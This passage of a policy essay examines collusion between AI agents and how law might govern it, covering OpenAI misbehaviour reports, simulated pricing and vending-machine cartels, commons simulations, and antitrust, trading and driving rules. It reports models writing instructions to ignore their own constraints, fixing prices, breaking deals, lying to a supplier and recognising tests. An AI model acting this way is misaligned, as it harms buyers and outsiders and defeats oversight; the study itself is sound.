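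A third report describes an unreleased model that altered the summaries it used to continue long tasks, adding instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances. The same model read each summary later in its work, but an agent that can slip such instructions to itself could presumably slip them to another agent.

OpenAI warns that the six reports describe individual cases and do not show how often misalignment occurs. The reports do show that its agents coordinated in unauthorised ways on more occasions than the two that made the news. The AZB's *OpenAI to Regularly Report AI Misbehavior in New Transparency Push* says that future reports will also cover coordination between AI models. If that is accurate, OpenAI has made such coordination a regular subject of its disclosures, although its risk tiers do not mention it.

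The standard is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to publish. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan shortly before the standard came out that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that he would prefer wider laws covering every company. OpenAI calls the standard a first step and says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. A common standard would be especially useful for incidents involving several companies' agents, because each company may have seen only its own side.

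In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors get access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it. That study could include groups of agents colluding, though OpenAI's published outline does not mention them. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Transluce will look for what is missing from OpenAI's alignment tests, so it could ask for tests with more than one agent.

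## Experiments on collusion and cooperation between AI agents

A regulator would need tests that give consistent results for the same model before setting a pass mark for how agents treat one another. In simulations, researchers have repeatedly seen agents keep prices high, form cartels and exhaust shared resources. But a model's results can change depending on its partners, the wording of its instructions and whether it identifies the situation as a likely test. The evidence could support a ban on a few specific acts, such as proposing a price agreement, but not yet a general score for cooperation.

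### Pricing agents that never exchange a message

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profit, but it could not contact its rival and was not told how demand worked. Across 42 runs, the agents consistently kept prices above the competitive level, the price at which neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its own price.

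The agents sometimes expressed concern about price wars in their written plans. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so fear of retaliation probably contributed to the high prices. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

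In most such experiments, every seller runs the same model, but Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, used the cheapest models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Four firms sold similar products, again without communicating. At the competitive price of 1.33, each firm would earn about 0.08 per period. If all four charged the monopoly price of 2.05, each would earn about 0.20. But a firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34, so each had a strong incentive to undercut.

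Lee measured collusion as the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the firms earned. A profit of 0.14 is about halfway between the two, so it scores about 50%. In markets where all four firms ran the same model, the average score over 20 runs was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. The GPT firms earned less than the competitive profit because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. On average, buyers in the GPT markets did slightly worse than under a monopoly, so a test based only on profit would have missed the harm to buyers.

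Lee used one prompt and one kind of market, and set the models to reason as little as possible. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what the same companies' frontier models would do.

### A lake that needs restraint

The agents in the pricing experiments cooperated too much. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether agents cooperate enough to preserve a shared resource. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules of one version. A lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and in each round every agent decides how many to take. The remaining fish then double, up to 100, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5. If five agents take 10 each, the 50 remaining fish double back to 100, so the group can catch 600 over 12 rounds. If each takes 20 in the first round, the group empties the lake and catches only 100.

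According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the shared resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about long-term consequences. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger closed models sustained it more often. But in a 2025 experiment on contributions to a common fund, models built for reasoning left more of the contributing to others. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites several such results to argue that any evaluation should specify the environment instead of treating cooperation as a stable property of a model.

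*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026) uses a version of GovSim in which five agents discuss rules for their fishery, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can penalise excessive catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group and then voted them down, so they evidently had the capability to solve the problem but often lacked the propensity to accept the solution. More extensive reasoning and a stock of resources at the start both helped somewhat.

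In the hardest setting, the fishery cannot support all five agents through fishing alone, so a vote to expel one might save the other four. A regulator would have to decide whether such a vote counts as cooperation before it could score the test.

### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, uses a richer simulation in which agents can write to one another. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the "arena" version, several models run machines at the same location. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the arena version in early 2026 and the price of bottled water rose to $3.

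Later models varied a good deal in how much they colluded. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that over five arena games in June, Claude Fable 5 was the only model that started cartels, and that Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations while GPT-5.5 never did. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 fixed prices in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

The next arena games included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). Inc. Russia (2026) describes one deal in which Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the cut. Sol then complained to the simulated management and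 demanded a penalty for Opus 5. Across the games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one.

By September the results had changed again. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had started or joined cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 joined none, and it considered colluding about thirty times but decided against it each time. This is encouraging because it suggests that a developer can release a capable model that refuses to fix prices.

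The comparison isn't clean, though, because Opus 5 had played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed cartels, while Opus 5.5 played only four games, against different rivals. A model that colluded in one game out of ten would have a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of not colluding in any of four games. The thirty or so rejections make luck a less likely explanation, but they do not show how Opus 5.5 would respond to every partner.

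Opus 5.5 was still not honest in general, though it would have passed a test that checked only for cartels. It once cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

An agent can also serve its owner badly when there is no cartel. For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market at Microsoft in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers compared how much customers gained from their purchases with the best possible result.

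When the customers' agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that result. With ordinary search, longer lists reduced customers' gains. In one market, going from 3 to 100 results cut them by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer.

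The customers and businesses were synthetic and the models are from 2025, so the percentages may be out of date. But the bias towards first offers would be hard to fix with a rule about how each agent must behave, because a business that answers quickly has done nothing wrong. The platform could instead hold back all offers until a deadline.

### Why one score is not enough

Lee's mixed markets show how much a model's result depends on its partners. Each row below gives the share of the profit gap that firms running one model captured. Where the partner was a different model, two firms ran each:

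| Model | Claude as partner | Gemini as partner | DeepSeek as partner | GPT as partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 95% | 27% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 88% | 72% | 59% | 52% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 39% | 87% | 24% | 26% |
| GPT-5 nano | −32% | 17% | −48% | −15% |

If a regulator failed any model that captured more than 50%, Claude would fail with Claude or Gemini as its partner and pass with the other two. Gemini would fail with every partner, but it captured only 9% in a market with one firm from each company. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since Lee ran each market only 20 times, but chance is less likely to explain Claude's fall from 79% to 27%.

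It is also unclear which model should fail the test. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini's high opening price helped keep overall prices up, while DeepSeek charged about six cents less and earned more. A regulator would blame Gemini or DeepSeek depending on whether it looked for the firm that raised prices or the one that profited most.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied collusion between DeepSeek-R1 agents that set prices. Two patient agents, which aimed at long-term profit, kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one agent was short-sighted and to 7% when one had less market data. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, but five raised them by only 3%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly reduced collusion, so a mixture of models does not always protect buyers.

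The wording of instructions also affects the prices agents set. Fish and colleagues gave some agents a prompt that stressed profitability and others a prompt that mentioned that a lower price usually brings more sales. Both groups priced above the competitive level, but the first charged substantially more. When asked, agents in the first group also said that lower prices increase sales, so the second prompt added no new information. A shopkeeper could easily write either prompt, and the model's developer would never see it.

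Studies differ on whether telling agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to such an instruction. According to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI*, which used a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices, found that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not. The two experiments used different markets and different sets of models, so neither refutes the other. Regulators still can't assume that a prompt instruction will make an agent comply.

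Agents may also behave differently because they suspect a test. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In another case, it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. As in the institutes' joint exercise, such suspicion could make an agent look either better or worse than it is. Testers don't know the direction of the error, so they can't adjust the pass mark to correct for it.

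The problem of models recognising tests may be growing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. A regulator could check simulations against records of real trading, but only after the agents were in use.

The remaining difficulty is telling harmful collusion from good cooperation, known as the boundary problem. Five agents agreeing to take only 10 fish each to save a lake could send exactly the same messages as five sellers cheating their customers by agreeing to supply only 10 units each to keep the price high. In Lee's experiment, Gemini and Claude agents used some form of "cooperate" or "coordinate" in their notes in about half of all periods, often while buyers were overpaying. Grading those notes for cooperative language would have given high scores to agents that were fixing prices.

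Breaking a promise can be equally ambiguous. When Sol cut its price to $2.14, it betrayed its partners but saved buyers a cent. In a simulation, this obstacle is easier to overcome than the others, because the designers know who the outsiders are and can calculate what they lose. Lee did this for buyers and found that, in the market with one model from each company, they kept 94% of the benefit they would have had from competition instead of a monopoly.

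### How many combinations there are

If results depend on partners, the obvious response is to test every combination. With 20 models, there are 190 pairs of different models and 20 in which a model meets itself, or 210 in all. Groups of three come to 1,540: 1,140 with three different models, 380 with two copies of one model and one of another, and 20 with three copies of the same model. Each new model adds more:

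| Group size | Possible groups of 20 models | Extra groups when a 21st model appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 210 | 21 |
| 3 | 1,540 | 231 |
| 4 | 8,855 | 1,771 |

Each group also needs many games. If a group forms a cartel in one game out of ten, a tester needs 29 games to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. According to Andon Labs, one simulated year without competitors costs $104 for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. At roughly $450 per agent, running 29 games for every pair would cost about $5.5 million in total, and doing the same for every group of three would cost about $60 million. Testing three versions of the prompt would triple both figures.

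A large developer could afford to test every pair of models. Testing all the larger groups would be hard to justify, especially as developers replace their models every few months. Lee made 176,000 calls to cheap models and still covered only 11 of the 35 possible four-agent groups that four models can form when a model can appear more than once.

Testers may not need to cover every possible partner, however. Lee found that one model can largely determine how a market behaves. Prices settled in 102 of 120 runs without GPT-5 nano but in only 11 of 100 with it. If the same is true of other models, testers could choose a few partners with different habits, such as starting with high prices, undercutting others and never settling on a price. Most research on shared resources cannot yet help with that choice. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026),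 for example, built each GovSim team from a single model to hold capability constant, so it did not test mixed teams.

### Starting with a few prohibited acts

A regulator can prohibit specific conduct without first measuring cooperation in general. It could start with a rule such as "an agent must not propose or accept an agreement with a competitor on minimum prices". Anyone who reads the emails in an arena game can see whether an agent has broken this rule. It would also apply to Sol's offer of a $2.15 minimum, even though Sol never meant to honor it.

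An agent's partners would matter less under this rule because making a proposal is the agent's own act. Testers could send every model the same scripted offers and count how many it accepted, then place it among rivals and count the offers it made. They would have to vary the prompts and disguise the test as well as they could. The rule seems achievable, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 took part in no cartels in their arena games. The samples are small, but the evidence for any broader standard is weaker.

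The rule's main weakness is that it would not cover the collusion that researchers have documented most thoroughly. The agents in the experiments by Fish, Keppo and Lee never proposed anything to one another. They raised prices or kept them high by watching what their rivals charged, and Lee's Claude agents captured 79% of the profit gap that way. A ban on explicit agreements might even push agents towards this method, though none of these experiments tested that.

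A fixed panel of partner agents could help testers detect silent collusion. Every new model would trade with the same partners in the same simulated markets. Running 29 games per pairing, with five partner models and a copy of the model itself, would cost about $157,000 at the prices above. The panel should include models whose weights are public, so that testers can keep using the same version. Lee could not rule out that a company had changed its model between two batches run a day apart.

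Developers could train their models to behave well with a known panel, so the regulator would need to keep some partners secret and replace others over time. Replacing them would make scores from different years harder to compare. The regulator would also need to measure harm to buyers, since profit alone would not show it in markets like GPT-5 nano's.

The present evidence would justify a duty to assess, under which developers would have to run such a panel and publish the result for each partner. It does not justify a numerical limit on silent collusion, because nobody has shown that a model's score with five partners predicts its behaviour with a sixth. A regulator could check this fairly easily by holding back one partner's result and seeing whether the others predict it.

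## Existing laws on how automated systems treat one another

Laws already govern how some automated systems treat one another. EU financial rules cover trading algorithms, a United Nations regulation covers cars that keep themselves in lane, and competition law covers pricing software. Engineers can check a trading algorithm or a car against most of its legal requirements before anyone relies on it. Competition law applies to almost any business, including one that uses a general-purpose AI agent to set prices. But it prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices as such, so agents that learn to keep prices high without communicating may escape it.

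### Trading algorithms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a method for developing and testing an algorithm before they first use it or substantially update it. The method must ensure that the algorithm "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions", still works in stressed markets and can be switched off if those conditions require it. An algorithm that only suggests trades for a person to carry out is exempt. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for meeting these requirements.

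One required check is a conformance test, which shows whether the algorithm works properly with a trading venue such as a stock exchange. The firm runs it before deploying or materially updating the algorithm, and again when the venue materially changes its own systems. The algorithm must interact as intended with the venue's matching logic, the rules that pair buyers with sellers, and must process the venue's data adequately. For example, the test should reveal whether an algorithm mistakes completed orders for failed ones and resends them. Because the test involves only the venue's systems, an algorithm could pass and still react badly to another firm's algorithm.

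The firm tests for disorderly trading separately, in an environment cut off from live trading. The regulation does not require that environment to contain other firms' algorithms. The firm must also run a yearly stress test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

Once the algorithm is trading, the firm must also block orders outside a set price range and limit the size of orders and the number of messages. If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The firm must also have "kill functionality", the regulation's term for the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue. To use it well, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader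 or client is behind each order.

The regulation does not mention the 2010 flash crash, which Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite as a case of automated systems reacting to one another, so it is hard to say how much the crash influenced it. Its controls nevertheless fit the problem closely. Tests in a calm market would have revealed little about such reactions, which is a good reason to test under stress. The firms also had no time to negotiate a joint halt, so each needs to be able to withdraw alone. Trading venues need controls too, since no single firm controls the whole market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires venues to have arrangements for managing volatility and for suspending a member's access.

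Some firms let clients trade under the firm's trading code. The firm stays responsible for those trades and must pass the clients' orders through its controls. If a client offers the same access to its own clients, the firm must be able to tell their orders apart, although it need not know who they are. A rule like this would make it easier to assign responsibility in Srinivasan's hypothetical chain of three companies' agents, because the company with direct access to the market would answer for everything sent through it.

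Regulation 2017/589 sets no fines itself. It supplements an EU directive on financial markets, which leaves penalties to national authorities, and a trading venue can also suspend a firm. The most important duty, that an algorithm must not contribute to disorderly trading, is hard to enforce because breaches are hard to prove. A supervisor can easily check whether an alert took longer than five seconds. Proving that one algorithm among hundreds contributed to a crash is much harder, and the articles on testing do not define "disorderly". The duty covers how an algorithm behaves toward others, but the regulation's precise numbers mostly apply to the firm's tests and controls.

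### Cars that keep their lane

UN Regulation 157, which covers the approval of cars with an Automated Lane Keeping System, is more precise about behaviour toward others. The system steers and controls speed in place of the driver. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. UNECE, the UN body responsible for it, calls it the first regulatory step for automated driving in traffic.

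The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment adopted in June 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules on changing lanes and responding to emergency vehicles. The rules on emergency vehicles address the kind of situation in which the two driving models trained by Hammond and colleagues blocked an ambulance. The UN has since worked on rules for automated driving in general.

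The clearest requirement concerns the distance to the vehicle in front. The text of the regulation on Lexploria, a legal database, gives a formula:

minimum distance = the car's speed × the required time gap

If a car is travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) and the required gap is 1.6 seconds, the minimum distance is about 27 metres. If another vehicle cuts in 15 metres ahead, the gap falls to 0.9 seconds. The car is not in breach at that moment, because another road user caused the shortfall. It must restore the full distance at the next available opportunity, and it may not brake harshly unless an emergency manoeuvre is needed. The limit on harsh braking presumably protects road users behind the car.

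Anyone with a record of speeds and distances could check most of this, although "next available opportunity" leaves some room for argument. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* describes a proposal to clarify how a separate paragraph, on collisions after a cut-in, uses the anticipated time to collision (how long before the vehicles would hit each other). The regulation also describes two model drivers, both "competent and careful", which can help an assessor decide whether a collision was preventable. Wagner, of the German Aerospace Centre, has set out the first steps for turning the requirements into a driver model for a traffic simulator, which would hardly be possible with requirements as general as "drive considerately".

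The manufacturer must obtain approval for the system. Some of the tests are physical and take place at approval, and the regulation also provides for audits and reporting. The main sanction in Europe is that a car may not use a non-conforming lane-keeping system on the highway.

The distance rule applies whether a person or a computer controls the other vehicle. It was written mainly for human drivers, but two lane-keeping cars from different manufacturers must each follow it when they meet. Because the car's duty does not depend on the other vehicle's software, testers can stage a cut-in without trying every pair of cars. This largely avoids the need to test many combinations, which makes collusion between AI agents so hard to measure.

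As in the prisoner's dilemma, the other side can exploit a rule like this. Drivers may learn that an automated car always makes room, and cut in front of it more often. The car usually loses only a few seconds, which is worth it to avoid a crash, but an agent that always gave way in a negotiation would cost its owner money every time.

### Why competition law looks for an agreement

European Sources Online summarises Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union as prohibiting agreements, decisions and concerted practices that can disrupt free competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement but knowingly replaces competition with cooperation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination . . ., or conspiracy" that unreasonably restrains trade. Neither provision prohibits charging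 a high price by itself.

The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a decision by a federal appeals court, sets out what a plaintiff has to show under section 1. There must be some form of agreement, such as a "meeting of minds" or a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of one, so they can rely on circumstantial evidence. Prices that rise together are not enough, because each company may have had its own reasons for raising them. The plaintiff also needs "plus factors" that point to an agreement. The court names three types, though it does not treat the list as complete:

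- a motive to fix prices
- conduct that would be against a company's interest if it were competing
- evidence that implies a traditional conspiracy

Suppose four shops in a town use separate AI agents to set prices. The agents see only one another's public prices and learn that undercutting leads to a price war, much as in the experiments by Fish and Lee. Prices rise in parallel. Each shop has a motive to keep them high, and each passes up the chance to undercut the others, apparently against its own interest. The Third Circuit accepts that in a market with few sellers, these two factors may mean only that the sellers watch one another. The plaintiff would then need evidence of a conspiracy, and there are no messages, promises or shared data. The claim would probably fail, although the buyers might be paying as much as they would to a cartel.

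This gap exists for a good reason. A shopkeeper who sees a competitor's prices and decides not to start a price war is behaving normally, and a court could hardly order a company to ignore its competitors' prices. If high parallel prices were illegal in themselves, judges would also have to decide what each price should have been. But software widens the gap because it can monitor prices constantly and respond at once.

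EU law has a similar gap, though possibly a narrower one. The European Commission's July 2023 *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* cover cooperation between competitors. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, they clarify that using an algorithm to carry out a pricing rule is likely to fall under Article 101 even without an explicit agreement. CMS's *The new EU rules on horizontal cooperation agreements* lists another of their principles, that an algorithm remains under the company's control, so a company can't defend itself by blaming its software for collusion. But EU courts let each company adapt independently to its competitors' observed behavior, and they would have to decide whether an agent that learns to match prices is doing more than that.

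In a March 2026 paper on AI agents, four British regulators acknowledged the evidence of collusion in simulated markets but considered existing regulatory frameworks adequate. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees an unresolved tension, since some of the harms the paper describes look different in kind from those the frameworks were designed for. This criticism is persuasive for silent collusion, at least regarding the agreement requirement.

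### Software that pools competitors' data

Courts have more evidence to consider when competitors use the same software and feed it their confidential data. In the case before the Third Circuit, hotel guests accuse several casino hotels in Atlantic City of fixing room prices through Rainmaker, a program owned by Cendyn. They allege that each hotel continuously sent the program its private prices and occupancy figures, that the program used all the hotels' data to recommend prices, and that the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. Hotels could override a price only with special permission, and Cendyn scored them on how often they did so.

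The guests also allege that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 at prices 25% higher. That would have raised room revenue by about 19% (0.95 × 1.25 = 1.19). Casino hotels usually want full rooms because guests gamble, so the court thought it odd that none of the hotels cut prices as rooms emptied, and it could think of no explanation other than collusion. On 29 July 2026, the court reversed a lower court's dismissal of the case.

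The court used a comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. If "a guy named Bob" could not lawfully collect confidential pricing plans from every company in a market and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably can't either. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, had objected that this reasoning might also make it illegal for petrol stations to use the same spreadsheet formulas. The court replied that the spreadsheets would not pass confidential data between competitors or give each one confidence that the others would not undercut it.

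Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a similar complaint about Las Vegas hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn* in 2025, as Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) explains. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case in April 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) think a dividing line is nevertheless emerging. Claims tend to survive if competitors gave the software confidential information that it pooled to recommend prices, and to fail if they did not. Under this test, two shops would not be liable just because their agents run on the same frontier model.

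The best-known case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants the following January. The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out a settlement in which RealPage admitted nothing but accepted detailed limits on its software:

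| Subject | What RealPage must do |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Stop using other owners' confidential data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training its models | Use other owners' confidential data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases |
| Limits on daily changes | Make them symmetrical, so that rents can fall as fast as they rise |
| Rejected recommendations | Not discourage or impede landlords from overriding a price |

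These terms come close to a conduct requirement for an algorithm. They identify who has the duty, specify in some detail what the software may do, and are backed by a court and a monitor. An inspector could check compliance by examining the data and code, without estimating what a competitive rent would have been. However, the terms bind only RealPage, and they do little about software that learns to match competitors' advertised rents, since they place few limits on the use of public data.

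A judge has approved the RealPage settlement, according to the Charlotte station WSOC-TV, and MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) dates the approval to May. A federal court has since refused to dismiss several states' claims against the company, according to Perlman's *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (2026).

In a separate case in Tennessee, a court approved renters' settlements with RealPage and landlords, according to a 15 October filing reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The accompanying dismissal covers only the defendants that settled, so claims against any others could continue. Earlier that month, renters had asked the court to let them sue as a class (Monterose, 2026, *Renters Seek Class Cert. For RealPage Antitrust Suit*).

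The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains its July settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes. It argues that landlords agreed with RealPage to align their prices when they adopted its software with the understanding that it would probably do this. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* interprets this to mean that such an agreement requires no backroom deal or direct contact between competitors.

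If courts accepted that theory, many more companies would be at risk, since they often know that competitors use the same pricing tool. But Willow Bridge settled, so its case did not test the theory, and the government's complaint also relied on shared confidential data. The theory also might not cover the four shops, because their agents have no common supplier whose product they adopted to align prices.

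### California's AB 325

California has tried to make such cases easier to bring with *AB 325*, which amended the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, from 1 January 2026. The amendment prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that an algorithm is "common" if it has at least two users and uses competitor data to set prices or other commercial terms.

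AB 325 also makes it illegal to coerce another company into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends. Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) treats this coercion rule as a new basis for liability. The rule could matter for a supplier that penalises customers for overriding its prices. Another law, SB 763, adds civil penalties under the Cartwright Act and raises the maximum criminal penalties, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

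The definition is broad. As quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, it covers "any methodology" used by two or more persons, and the competitor data it refers to is not limited to confidential data. If the four shops all used the same model to respond to one another's public prices, that model might well be a common pricing algorithm, but a different model at each shop probably would not be, even if the prices were identical.

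A plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, describes the prohibition on agreements as covering the same conduct as before but with a lower pleading standard, the test a complaint has to pass before a case can proceed. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a complaint under the new standard must make a conspiracy plausible but need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The shops would find it harder to have the case dismissed merely by saying that their agents might have acted independently, but independent action would remain a valid defence at trial.

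In January, Morgan Lewis considered it an open question whether the lower standard applies in federal court. If it does not, plaintiffs will have a reason to sue in California state court.

### What makes these rules workable

The rules differ most in how much a regulator can do before anyone suffers harm:

| | Trading algorithms | Lane-keeping cars | Pricing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The investment firm | The manufacturer | Any company in an agreement, including a software supplier |
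| Required behaviour | Do not contribute to disorderly trading | Keep a minimum distance and restore it after a cut-in | Do not fix prices with competitors |
| Test | Conformance and stress tests before use, then live monitoring | Tests for approval, then audits and reporting | A court examines the evidence afterwards |
| Sanction | National penalties or suspension from a venue | No approval | Fines, damages or court orders |

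An automated system is easier to test and to stop when it operates in a known setting. A trading firm knows which exchange its algorithm will use, and the exchange can set rules for everyone, record every order and halt trading. Lane-keeping cars use a particular kind of road, so engineers can list most of what the cars will encounter. A general-purpose model has no single setting. The same model may negotiate a purchase and later edit shared files, and its developer does not know which other agents it will interact with.

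Requiring approval lets the authorities control a system before it causes trouble. An investment firm needs a licence, and a car needs approval before it goes on the road. A frontier model's provider is usually easy to identify and has duties to assess risk under the EU AI Act, but it does not need a regulator's approval to release the model. A company or private user does not normally need a licence to run an agent either. Existing licensing rules do cover some uses of agents. If an investment firm let an agent built on a general-purpose model place orders by itself, the trading rules would apply to the firm, but the model's developer would have no duty under those rules merely for supplying the model.

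Such laws also work better when the harm is easy to observe. A camera can record a following distance, and an exchange can detect a price collapse. Overcharging is harder to detect because somebody has to estimate what buyers would have paid under competition. Some harms caused by general-purpose agents, such as a break-in at another company, are just as visible, but others leave little trace. When two people's agents haggle over a used car, there may be no public price to compare the result with and no third party who saw the conversation.

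Competition law shows that a rule can work without a fixed venue or prior approval, though enforcing it takes longer. The Atlantic City hotel guests allege that the price-fixing began no later than June 2018. More than eight years after that date, they have established only that their case may proceed.

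## Legal routes to requiring cooperative conduct

No law in force in December 2026 clearly requires developers to make their agents cooperate without harming outsiders. A regulator, a court or a marketplace could still try to impose such a duty. Applying each possible route to the same hypothetical case is the easiest way to compare them.

### Two agents and a shortage of medicine

A wholesaler receives 10,000 doses of an antibiotic each month. Two hospital groups need 3,000 doses each, and the region's small clinics need the other 4,000. Both hospital groups buy through AI agents. Developer A makes the first group's agent and the model it runs on. A start-up built the second group's agent on developer B's model. Each group has told its agent never to let the hospitals run out.

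The two agents agree that each will keep 2,000 spare doses for the other in case of an emergency. Each therefore orders 5,000, and the wholesaler has nothing left for the clinics. Twenty clinic patients become seriously ill because their treatment comes late, and the clinics spend €300,000 on emergency supplies from abroad.

Both agents followed their instructions and kept their promises to each other. Their pact made both hospital groups safer but left the clinics short of doses, so it was collusion rather than cooperative conduct. Because the pact didn't fix a price, it is an awkward case for competition law. If only one agent had ordered 5,000, the clinics would still have received 2,000 doses, so each agent's extra order accounts for half of the shortage.

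### Routes under the AI Act

The AI Act offers four ways to impose or encourage a rule against such pacts:

| Route | Condition | Whom it binds | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for mitigation | An evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level | The provider that receives the request | A possible fine |
| A revised code of practice | The AI Office facilitates a review and companies sign the result | Signatories | The company finds it harder to show that it complies with the Act |
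| Common rules | The AI Office deems the code inadequate | Every provider with the duties that the rules implement | A possible fine for breaching the underlying duty |
| A harmonised standard | A European standards body adopts it and the EU publishes its reference | Nobody directly | The company has to show compliance in another way |

The European Commission can request mitigation under Article 93 only for a risk at Union level, so one region's shortage would not justify a request. If the same two products bought medicine for thousands of hospitals and made such pacts wherever they met, the AI Office could evaluate both models and cite the code's entry on collusion. The Commission could then ask developers A and B to train their models to refuse pacts that drain a supply others need. That would be a conduct requirement for two companies, but only after the office had gathered its evidence,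 and other developers' agents could go on making the same pact. The Commission could not make this request of the start-up, because it provides an agent and not a model.

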